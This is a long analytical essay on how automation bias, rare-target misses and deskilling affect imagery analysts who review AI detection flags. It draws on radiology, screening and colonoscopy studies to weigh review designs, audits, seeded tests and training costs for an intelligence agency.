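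Analysts can also trust the machine too little and reject a correct flag. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

Relying on the lack of a flag isn't always a lapse of attention, because a machine-first rule discourages analysts from opening unflagged images.

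### Why reviewers reject real targets

In the invented search of 90,000 tiles, the software raised 468 flags, but only 18 showed real missile sites. The reviewer should therefore reject 25 flags for each one accepted. Experiments on visual search suggest that people in this position start to reject real targets too.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in 2005, using simulated baggage scans. Participants missed 7 percent of targets when half the bags contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when only one in 100 did, according to *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013).

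When most searches find nothing, people may give up sooner or demand more evidence before they say yes. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, write that studies consistently find a shift in the threshold for saying yes, not a loss of the ability to tell targets from other objects. Some misses happen because people say no out of habit, and when another team let people correct their last answer, many caught these mistakes. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention.

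Experts make these errors too. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that radiologists missed 30 percent of those cancers in the clinic. In a separate session where half the cases had cancer, six radiologists missed 12 percent of the same cancers.

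The chance of spotting a target depends on how rare its type is, as well as how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. An analyst could similarly overlook the only launcher in a queue full of correctly flagged transport planes.

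Software changes how rare targets are in the images a person reviews. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe points out that if AI removed half of all mammograms from radiologists' workload, the share with cancer would rise only from 0.4 to 0.8 percent. In the missile search, flagging raises the share of tiles with a site much more, from 0.02 percent to about 4 percent. But it leaves two sites among roughly 89,500 unflagged tiles, so anyone who checks those tiles faces a far harder search than the original one.

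The effect may be smaller in some imagery work. When novices reviewed candidate missile sites in China for the University of Missouri team, fewer than one candidate in 100 was real, yet their recall averaged almost 86 percent. A ring of launch pads is easier to recognise than an early cancer. Feedback also seems to matter. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) found that people missed more rare targets when told after each trial whether they had been right, but not reliably when they got no feedback. Imagery analysts seldom find out quickly whether a rejected flag was a real site, but they do see hundreds of obviously wrong flags, which may teach them to expect flags to be wrong.

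### Following wrong advice

In the experiments closest to imagery analysis, people identified aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, practised five times, and then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten more aircraft. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

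People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with some background in AI and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. People who got every practice question right switched 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. Many of the switches corrected a mistake, so these figures measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them.

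In 2025, Kahn and her co-authors ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier questions, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimate that the cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

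The cadets had more training in AI, which may explain the gap, but the experiment can't separate that from the rest of their education or from the three years between the surveys.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. Each cadet answered five easier questions and received AI advice on about four in nine of them. That makes roughly 524 trials with advice, close to the 516 the paper counts. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer, so the cadet had nothing to change.

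Radiology research has found much larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

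| Radiologists' experience | After a correct suggestion | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave more protection in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When software wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 percent. For very experienced readers it stayed at 63 percent. Experience may have helped more here because a mark on a blood vessel points to something a reader can check, while a rating on a scale is partly a matter of judgment. If so, an experienced imagery analyst should be fairly good at rejecting a reservoir that software has marked as a missile site, but may be more easily misled by a label that misidentifies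 a blurred T-72 tank as a T-90.

### Trusting the absence of a flag

Neither of the aircraft experiments tested errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The best recent evidence again comes from breast screening. For *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, examine 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software failed to mark. Readers found a median of 71 percent of those cancers on their own and 39 percent with the software.

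Eye tracking showed that the readers looked slightly less at those cases with AI, making 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47, but that change seems too small to explain the drop. Many readers probably saw the suspicious area and judged it harmless, perhaps because the software hadn't marked it. But the readers also cleared more of the healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked, 39 percent compared with 21 percent. They may have been more reluctant to report cancer in the second round, in which case trust in the software accounts for only part of the drop.

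The study suggests that developers should concentrate on reducing misses, since readers can dismiss false marks. But cases with more marks take longer to read. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

People can also miss something obvious because they are looking for something else, with or without software. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small white nodules. The researchers had put a picture of a gorilla in one set of scans, and only four radiologists reported it. An analyst confirming a machine's aircraft count could similarly overlook a new building beside the runway. This is a serious problem for an agency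 that hopes its analysts will make discoveries while reviewing flags.

Analysts may still do better with software than without it. In a study of 150 women's mammograms reported by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 12 radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support and spent more time looking at the areas that contained tumours. A rough calculation shows how both this result and the British one can be true. Suppose there are 100 targets and the software misses ten. At the rates in the British study, analysts would find about four of those ten with the software and seven without it, a loss of about three. The software makes up for this if it helps them find at least four more of the other 90. In a search where nobody opens unflagged images, however, analysts will miss all ten.

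### How far the results apply to imagery analysts

Published experiments with working imagery analysts are scarce, so an agency must rely largely on research on doctors, baggage screeners and volunteers. Untrained people, radiologists and airport security officers have all shown a tendency to miss rare targets. Imagery analysts probably share it, though the size of the effect is much less certain.

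The studies of wrong advice contain far more machine errors than a good system would make. The software's suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases in the German-led radiology study and misleading in 28 of 60 in the British one. Readers might trust a more accurate system even more, which can make each remaining error harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

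Unlike the people in these tests, imagery analysts can look at last month's picture and order a radar image or a sharper one. But their targets may be camouflaged, and they may never learn what they missed. An agency could resolve much of this uncertainty by repeating the British study with its own analysts, using archived images of sites it has since confirmed.

### Four ways to arrange a review

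An analyst can make a judgment before seeing the machine's. This is easy when monitoring an airfield, because the analyst can count the aircraft and then reveal the software's count. It is harder with a queue of flags, because the analyst knows the software picked out every tile in it. The agency could mix in an equal number of unflagged tiles, but this would double the work and halve the share of tiles with real sites, making the rare-target problem worse.

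Judging first doesn't remove automation bias either. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered before seeing the advice, and some still switched to wrong answers. Those experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so they don't show how much the order helps. The clearest benefit of judging first is a record of what the analyst thought independently.

A second reader takes about as much work as the first. If each misses 30 percent of real sites and their misses are unrelated, only 9 percent of sites will be missed by both. In practice the share is likely to be higher, because a camouflaged site is hard for both readers to spot. Accepting a flag when either reader does also lets through more false ones. If each reader wrongly accepts 5 percent of the 450 false flags, and these errors are unrelated, the number of wrong acceptances rises from about 22 to 44.

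In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) say the evidence on paired reading is mixed and warn that the practice may be too expensive for many real tasks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments by Wolfe's group in which neither having two people search together nor forcing people to slow down improved detection of rare targets. Paired readers should at least work separately, because a second reader who can see the first one's answer may just agree with it.

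Showing the machine's confidence score takes almost no extra time. In RSNA's account of the radiology experiment, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output to reduce automation bias. In the aircraft test, cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when the advice came from a source that had been extensively tested and trained, and 4.6 percent when the source was still being tested and trained. The matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two. So trained users may respond sensibly to information about reliability, but a badly calibrated score would mislead them too. An agency should hide the score until the analyst has answered, or replace it with the share of similar flags that have proved correct in that region.

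Finally, an agency can require analysts to write down why they accepted a flag, which can reveal whether they saw the evidence themselves or relied on the machine. In a 2026 study of trainee radiologists, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some trainees who changed their rating after seeing AI output said the software had pointed out something they had overlooked, while others said they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. A supervisor can check a reason like "four launch pads around a command post" in the image, but not "the model scored it at 95 percent".

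There is little direct evidence that writing down reasons prevents errors. Asking for them only when an analyst accepts a flag could cause misses, because rejecting a flag becomes easier than accepting it. Reviewing the 468 flags takes about four hours at 30 seconds each, and the table estimates how much time writing reasons would add.

| Review design | Extra analyst time | Possible side effect |
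|---|---|---|
| Hide which tiles the software flagged, by mixing in 468 others | 4 hours | Real sites fall from 4 to 2 percent of the queue |
| Have a second person read every flag separately | 4 hours, plus time to settle disagreements | More wrong flags accepted if one yes is enough |
| Show the machine's score | Almost none | Analysts reject low-scoring real sites too quickly |
| Require a 20-second reason for each of 40 acceptances | 13 minutes | Rejecting becomes the easier choice |

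If an agency can add only one check, a second look at rejected flags is probably the most useful. Somebody usually looks again at a wrongly accepted flag when ordering a sharper image or writing a report, but nobody returns to a rejected one. Reviewing the 50 rejected flags with the highest scores would take 25 minutes.

### Estimating what everyone missed

An agency can check for the machine's misses by having analysts examine a random sample of unflagged images. This works well for common objects. Suppose software correctly flags 1,800 images that show aircraft and leaves 10,000 images unflagged. Analysts check 300 of the unflagged images and find aircraft in six, or 2 percent. That suggests about 200 misses among the 10,000 and a recall of 90 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for recall runs from about 81 to 96 percent, which is precise enough to be useful.

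Misses are much harder to measure when sites are rare. Suppose analysts check 3,000 random unflagged tiles from the regional search and find no missile sites. If a share *p* of all unflagged tiles contained a site, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*) raised to the power 3,000. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent, which is therefore the 95 percent upper bound on the share of unflagged tiles that contain a site. Dividing three by the sample size gives the same answer more quickly.

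Even a miss rate of 0.1 percent allows for about 90 missed sites across 90,000 tiles. In the example, the software had missed only two sites, and a sample of 3,000 tiles would include neither of them about 93 percent of the time. If the software had missed five, analysts would have to check about 45 percent of the tiles to be 95 percent sure of finding at least one. That would take one person roughly 26 hours at the speed of the Missouri students who searched by eye.

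The calculation also assumes that the people checking the sample miss nothing, but people miss the most under these conditions. If they overlook 30 percent of the sites in the sample, the upper bound rises from 90 missed sites to nearly 130.

Analysts can find more misses in the same time by checking tiles that scored just below the flagging threshold than by checking random ones. But they can't apply the miss rate in those tiles to the whole region, because the software scored them higher than the other unflagged tiles. A sensible audit would include both kinds of tile and report the two results separately.

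Another method is to insert images of known sites and count how many are found. If an agency inserts 50 known sites and finds 45, its estimated recall is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 78 to 97 percent. The agency should insert the images before the software runs and record the result of each step. If the software flags 47 of the 50 and analysts accept 45 of those, the software missed three sites and the analysts wrongly rejected two, so retraining the model could address only the software's three misses.

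Airports already do something similar. As Becker and colleagues explain, many countries require a system that projects fake images of guns or explosives into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. When a screener spots one, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. An imagery agency would also need to tell analysts immediately when they had flagged a test image, to keep a fake missile site out of a report.

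Seeding can also help reviewers find real targets. Becker's team had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in a tenth of the ordinary trials. The students missed a smaller share of those Ts when the team added 50 test trials, with feedback after each. About half the students got the test trials in a single batch, with a T in half of them. The rest got them spread among the ordinary trials, with a T in every one. Both versions helped about equally. Later experiments suggested that the seeds worked by making targets seem more common.

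That benefit also makes reviewers' usual recall harder to measure. Adding 47 seeded sites to the 468 flags would raise the share of real sites in the queue from about 4 to 13 percent. Reviewers may then do better than on an ordinary day, in which case the test overstates their usual recall. The hospital study reduced this problem by spreading its 100 cases over nine months.

The seeds must also resemble what the agency is looking for. When Becker's students searched for both Ts and Os, the seeds helped mainly with whichever letter appeared more often among them. Seeding ring-shaped missile sites might do little to help analysts find the semicircular kind that the Missouri team found facing Taiwan. Every seed is a site that somebody has already found, so the agency can learn little from the estimated recall about better-hidden sites and nothing about types that nobody has recognised yet.

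Seeding doesn't clearly beat a second reader either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not help readers detect more cancer than having two people read each mammogram. But an agency can seed far fewer images than it would have to read twice, and seeding also lets it measure recall.

### From a machine's score to a written judgment

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets US intelligence agencies' standards for written analysis. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain their uncertainty, and separate the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. It also assigns numerical ranges to words for likelihood. "Roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 percent, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent.

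The directive distinguishes confidence from likelihood. An analyst's confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning, and the analyst must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A machine's "confidence score" is closer to an estimate of likelihood, and often a poor one. A score of 90 percent therefore doesn't justify writing "high confidence", or even "very likely".

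Suppose software flags a shape as a mobile launcher with a score of 90 percent, but the agency's records show that only 40 percent of such flags in the region have been correct. An analyst who hasn't seen the score also identifies it as a launcher. Working alone, this analyst recognises 80 percent of real launchers and mistakes 10 percent of similar-looking flagged objects for launchers. Based on the agency's records, the odds that the flagged object is a launcher are two to three. The analyst is eight times as likely to identify a real launcher as one as to mistake a similar-looking object for one, so the agreement raises the odds to 16 to three. That is a probability of 84 percent, so the report can call the object "very likely" a launcher.

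Now suppose the analyst saw the score first and tends to agree with it, accepting 95 percent of real launchers and 60 percent of other objects. The analyst's agreement then multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, and the probability is 51 percent, a "roughly even chance". The image, the software and the analyst's answer are the same in both cases. An agency can make this calculation only if it records whether its analysts judged before seeing the score and knows how often they are right when they do and when they don't.

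A good report on the first case might say that the object is very likely a mobile launcher. A separate sentence could express moderate confidence in that judgment, because it depends on a single image and the model has had little testing in snow. The description of sources should state that software made the first detection and give the model's version and its record on similar images. The report should also mention other possibilities, such as a fuel truck or a decoy.

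Reports that something is absent need the same care. A good summary of the search above would say that it found 18 missile sites, that software screened every tile, and that analysts found nothing in a sample of 3,000 unflagged tiles. It would also say that this sample can't rule out dozens more sites, which a decision maker planning a flight over the region would want to know. "There are no other missile sites in the region" would be a bad summary because it leaves out that uncertainty.

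These rules cover how analysts express uncertainty, but Pierson finds that doctrine on machine scores is lacking, so two analysts could describe the same score in different words.

### Who answers for an error

Analysts are personally responsible for their judgments, and Dratsch suggests that feeling accountable for a decision can reduce automation bias. So an analyst who confirms a reservoir as a missile site, with a clear image and enough time to study it, should answer for the mistake. But it would be unfair to blame an analyst for missing a site in an image that the agency's rules kept out of the queue. The manager who set the threshold and decided not to sample the unflagged images should answer for the missed site.

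Managers also decide how much time analysts have for each review. If they allow five seconds per flag, an analyst's signature shows little more than that someone clicked a button. Kahn and colleagues argue that if military standing orders tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting error comes from the senior people who wrote the orders, not from an operator's bias.

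The people who test a model should be responsible for the accuracy of the results they publish, and the people who deploy it should be responsible for using it only in conditions the tests covered. A commander who acts on a report has to answer for ignoring its warnings. Commanders reportedly ignored warnings about old target records before the Minab strike. When software issues products with no analyst involved, the agency needs a named official who approved the rule for releasing them, because otherwise no one would be responsible for an error.

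Finding the cause of a mistake requires a record made at the time. For each flag, the software can save the image, the model version, the score, what the analyst saw and in what order, the time the analyst spent and the decision. It should also log which images it passed over and which of those anyone checked. Investigators could then tell whether a missed launcher was in an image that nobody opened or in the day's 400th flag, which an analyst rejected after two seconds.

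## Keeping analysts able to do the work themselves

Analysts catch a machine's mistakes using skills that most of them learned by reading images without help. When a machine screens the images first, they get less of that practice. They may have more time for discovery, as Kalweit hoped, but may slowly become worse at it.

### How monitoring might train the eye

Analysts notice what is out of place by comparing it with their memory of what is normal, as NPIC's interpreters did in Cuba. They build much of that memory by repeatedly checking known sites. Researchers recognised the silo fields at Yumen and Hami largely because others had been watching Jilantai. If software had watched Jilantai and reported only "new construction", perhaps nobody would have asked what the domes there were for.

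If machines take over monitoring, discovery may not suffer for years, because today's analysts learned the job before automation. If a tenth of the staff left each year, regardless of experience, about 35 percent of today's analysts would remain after ten years, and most of their colleagues would have learned mainly by reviewing flags. The agency could report good results from automation for most of that decade.

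*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that people who run industrial processes lose skills they don't use. Experienced operators could move a process smoothly to a new setting with very few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot the target and had to correct. Bainbridge warned, in a passage quoted in *AI and the ironies of automation*, that an experienced operator who had only been monitoring an automated process might now be an inexperienced one. That person still has to take over when the automation fails. Bainbridge also argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder, in a line quoted in Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020). For an imagery analyst, the easy part might be counting aircraft at a familiar airfield, and the difficult part working out what a strange building is for.

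But the argument about analysts depends on two more claims: that knowing what is normal at listed sites helps at unlisted ones, and that other kinds of work don't teach the same thing equally well. Neither is obvious. For example, ten years of watching Russian airfields may not help an analyst much with a Chinese chemical plant.

### Losing a skill, never learning it, and giving way

People use "deskilling" for several problems that need different remedies. An analyst with 15 years' experience may become less thorough after a few years of reviewing flags, but some practice would probably restore most of the skill. A recruit who has only ever reviewed flags never learned the skill and needs to be taught it.

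Another analyst may see that a flagged "missile site" is a reservoir but accept the flag anyway. Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence, describes the pressure to do this in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. An expert who overrules the machine and is wrong has to defend that decision, so agreeing can seem safer. More practice at reading images won't help this analyst much if managers punish analysts more for wrongly rejecting a flag than for wrongly accepting one.

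People used to having help may also try less hard. In a test, this looks the same as lost skill, but it could disappear within days.

### What happened when doctors worked without the software

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

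In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. It was on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before and after the software arrived, leaving out the first 100 at each centre while the doctors got used to it.

| Examinations | Number | Share that found an adenoma |
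|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With the software | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms.

The last row makes the result harder to interpret. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which such software raised detection by about eight points. If the patients and the doctors' skills had stayed the same, detection with the software should have been well above 28.4 percent, but it was below that figure. Perhaps the doctors had become worse even with help, this software helped less than usual, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the free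 capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382.

Venet Osmani, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggested that this heavier workload could have tired the doctors or left them less time. Osmani also doubted that such experienced people could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. The number of advanced adenomas found per unaided examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. This is somewhat reassuring, but advanced adenomas were too rare for the result to be conclusive. Budzyń and colleagues later said their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

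A Norwegian trial found no lasting effect from using AI software in colonoscopy. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

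| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. But the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the one in Poland. The software also gave these doctors no measurable benefit while it was on, so they may never have come to rely on it.

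Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after the software is removed. This wouldn't help an intelligence agency much, because it has no plans to remove the software. Its analysts would be more like the Polish doctors, using the machine most of the time and working without it when they check unflagged images or search for a launcher that the model can't recognise.

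Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues. After the software was introduced, doctors' detection without it held steady and the best doctors improved faster, though doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons. In 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study.

None of this research tested imagery analysts, and it measured only whether doctors could still find a familiar kind of growth. Even if the Polish result holds up, it wouldn't show that an analyst who stops monitoring airfields gets worse at noticing a new kind of weapons plant.

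### Whether the old skills are still worth keeping

Some of the work that machines take over may never have taught analysts much. An analyst probably learns a lot from the first 20 images of an airfield and very little from the next 200, most of which show the same aircraft in the same places. John Cain complained in 1963 about highly trained people doing this sort of scanning. Doctors may learn in a similar way. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies. If image reading is similar, a recruit might need an intensive period of unaided work but not a whole career of it.

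There is too much imagery for analysts to go back to reading it all by hand. When machines do the scanning, people need other skills, such as knowing when a model is likely to fail. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, call this shift "skill reallocation" and compare it to the effect of calculators and autopilots. They consider it unsafe only if institutions don't preserve the skills people need when the automation is absent or wrong.

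Pierson notes that a generation of analysts is being replaced between 2026 and 2030, and sees this as a chance to modernise their methods along with the technology. But if the argument about monitoring is right, the agency will most need experienced analysts during those years, to teach the new ones.

Correcting the machine can be good training too. An analyst who labels 500 vehicles has to decide which are launchers and which are fuel trucks, and a colleague who checks the labels can point out mistakes. Analysts rarely get that feedback from ordinary scanning.

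How much analysts learn this way depends on which images they see. If they correct only the machine's flags, they'll learn a good deal about what it confuses but almost nothing about what it misses. The Norwegian trial also suggests that working with software doesn't necessarily improve people's skill without it. The inexperienced doctors did an average of 93 examinations each with software pointing out growths, and found more while it was on. Without it, they were not clearly better than when they started. But three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a small improvement.

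The reply is convincing about repetitive counting at familiar sites, but much less so about a recruit's first year or two, when even an ordinary airfield is unfamiliar.

### What NGA asks of recruits and staff

Besides taking the training now required of all staff, new NGA hires must "prove some capability of AI and data management", Rear Admiral Baker told Defense One in June 2026. NGA had earlier announced a separate course and certificate, GEOINT Responsible AI Training, for everyone who writes or uses its AI.

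These requirements should help analysts understand the machine's errors, but they don't test whether analysts can read an image without it. NGA may well teach and test that elsewhere. Albon (2025) reported in *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025* that one of the agency's aims for that year was to build trust between analysts and AI systems. Training meant to build that trust should include plenty of cases in which the machine is wrong. Otherwise, the training could make analysts less willing to overrule the machine.

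Sasha Muth, NGA's deputy director of human development, warned in April 2026 that the agency could lose a lot of expertise within five years by automating tasks that had helped people understand their tradecraft. She was speaking at a panel about personnel work and mentioned learning the complexities of HR, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA taking cautious approach to AI adoption in human resources* (2026). Her reasoning applies just as well to imagery, but her remark isn't evidence that NGA's imagery analysts are losing skill.

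According to CyberScoop's *Spy agency officials say job loss anxiety, moving fast ‘safely’*, NGA plans to spend three to five years changing its workforce and technology. In 2026 it was setting up structures for when and how analysts use AI, and reviewing the qualifications for entry-level jobs. Muth said that many employees feared losing their jobs. That fear may make them reluctant to train what seems to be their replacement, or to admit that they find working without AI harder than they used to.

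The staff cuts of 2025 probably made teaching harder. That February, US spy agencies offered employees deferred resignation, which let them leave early and stay on the payroll for several months (Defense One, 2025). The offer probably appealed most to people near retirement, who include many of the best mentors. Agencies can hire replacements fairly quickly, but the recruits won't have the same experience.

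Teaching recruits also competes with coaching the models and with discovery for the remaining experts' time.

### What it would cost to keep the skills

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the software off. In a letter published alongside theirs, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov propose the same for trainees, along with formal tests and extra teaching on unusual-looking growths. An imagery agency could similarly teach recruits about sites with unusual layouts, such as the semicircular missile site facing Taiwan.

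The table estimates the cost of four remedies for the invented group of 100 analysts who together work 4,000 hours a week.

| Remedy | Assumptions | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled unaided work | Two hours a week for each analyst | 200 |
| Blind tests with known answers | One hour a quarter for each analyst, plus 60 hours to prepare the test | 12 |
| Rotation between monitoring and discovery | 20 analysts move each quarter, and each spends 40 hours learning the new work | 62 |
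| Apprenticeships | Ten recruits each spend four hours a week with an experienced analyst | 80 |

The total is 354 hours a week, about half of the 700 that automation saved in the earlier example. Time spent on discovery would still rise from 400 hours to 746.

Unaided work takes the most time, but some of it can serve as work the agency needs anyway. For example, an analyst who counts the aircraft at an airfield before seeing the software's count would also find some of the machine's misses. Checking unflagged tiles is useful as an audit but makes poor practice by itself, because an analyst might look at thousands without finding anything.

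Blind tests should include some images with no machine output and others with output that is deliberately wrong. An analyst who does well on the first set and badly on the second can read images but has trouble overruling the machine. Managers could then look at how they treat analysts who disagree with the machine.

Rotation lets analysts use what they know about normal activity when they search for new sites, and lets those who mostly search refresh that knowledge. If analysts move too often, though, nobody will know any site well. In the example, each analyst moves about once every 15 months, which may already be too often for complicated sites.

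In an apprenticeship, the recruit and an experienced analyst could read the same new images separately and then compare notes. The recruit would hear why a strange-looking shed is normal at one base and worrying at another, which a label like "building" doesn't explain. The number of experienced analysts limits how many recruits can be taught this way. If five of them share the ten recruits, each spends eight hours a week teaching. If two of the five leave, the other three each spend more than 13 hours, a third of their working time.

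An agency that can't do all this should start with the tests and the apprenticeships, which together take 92 hours a week. The tests will show whether experienced analysts need more unaided practice. Waiting for test results is riskier with recruits, because by the time they do badly, the people who could have taught them may have retired.

### How to tell whether skill is falling

An agency should measure analysts' recall and precision on images with known contents rather than count discoveries, which depend on what other countries build and where satellites look. As van de Sande and colleagues suggest for doctors, it should keep separate scores for work with and without the machine. If only the combined score is available, improvements in the model can hide a decline in the analysts' skill. The agency should also record how often analysts reject the machine's answer when it is wrong and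 when it is right.

The Polish study shows why the tests have to be equally difficult. Testers could divide a large bank of images at random into several sets and give different sets to different analysts each time, so that an unusually hard set doesn't look like a loss of skill. Some of the images should show unfamiliar kinds of site, since a test of only airfields does little to measure how well analysts find unknown activity.

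The tests also need to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80 to 70 percent, testers need about 290 targets in each period, assuming the results are independent. Thirty analysts with ten targets each would be enough, though each analyst's own score would mean very little. Detecting a fall of six points, like the one in Poland, would take about 770 targets in each period.

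Staff turnover can also lower the average detection rate without any analyst getting worse. Suppose 40 experienced analysts find 85 percent of targets and 60 newer ones find 70 percent, for an average of 76 percent. If newer analysts replace 20 of the experienced ones, the average falls to 73 percent. The agency therefore has to follow the same analysts over time to find out whether they are losing skill, and it should compare recruits with earlier recruits at the same length of service to find out whether they are failing to acquire it.

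Few agencies are likely to have the old scores for that second comparison, but they can test new recruits instead. An agency could randomly assign 40 recruits to two groups of 20. One group would spend its first six months monitoring sites by hand, and the other would monitor the same sites by reviewing flags. Each recruit would then search unfamiliar regions without help, where there would be 15 known but unusual sites to find. That gives 300 targets per group, enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points, and the agency would know within a year whether monitoring by hand makes people better at discovery.
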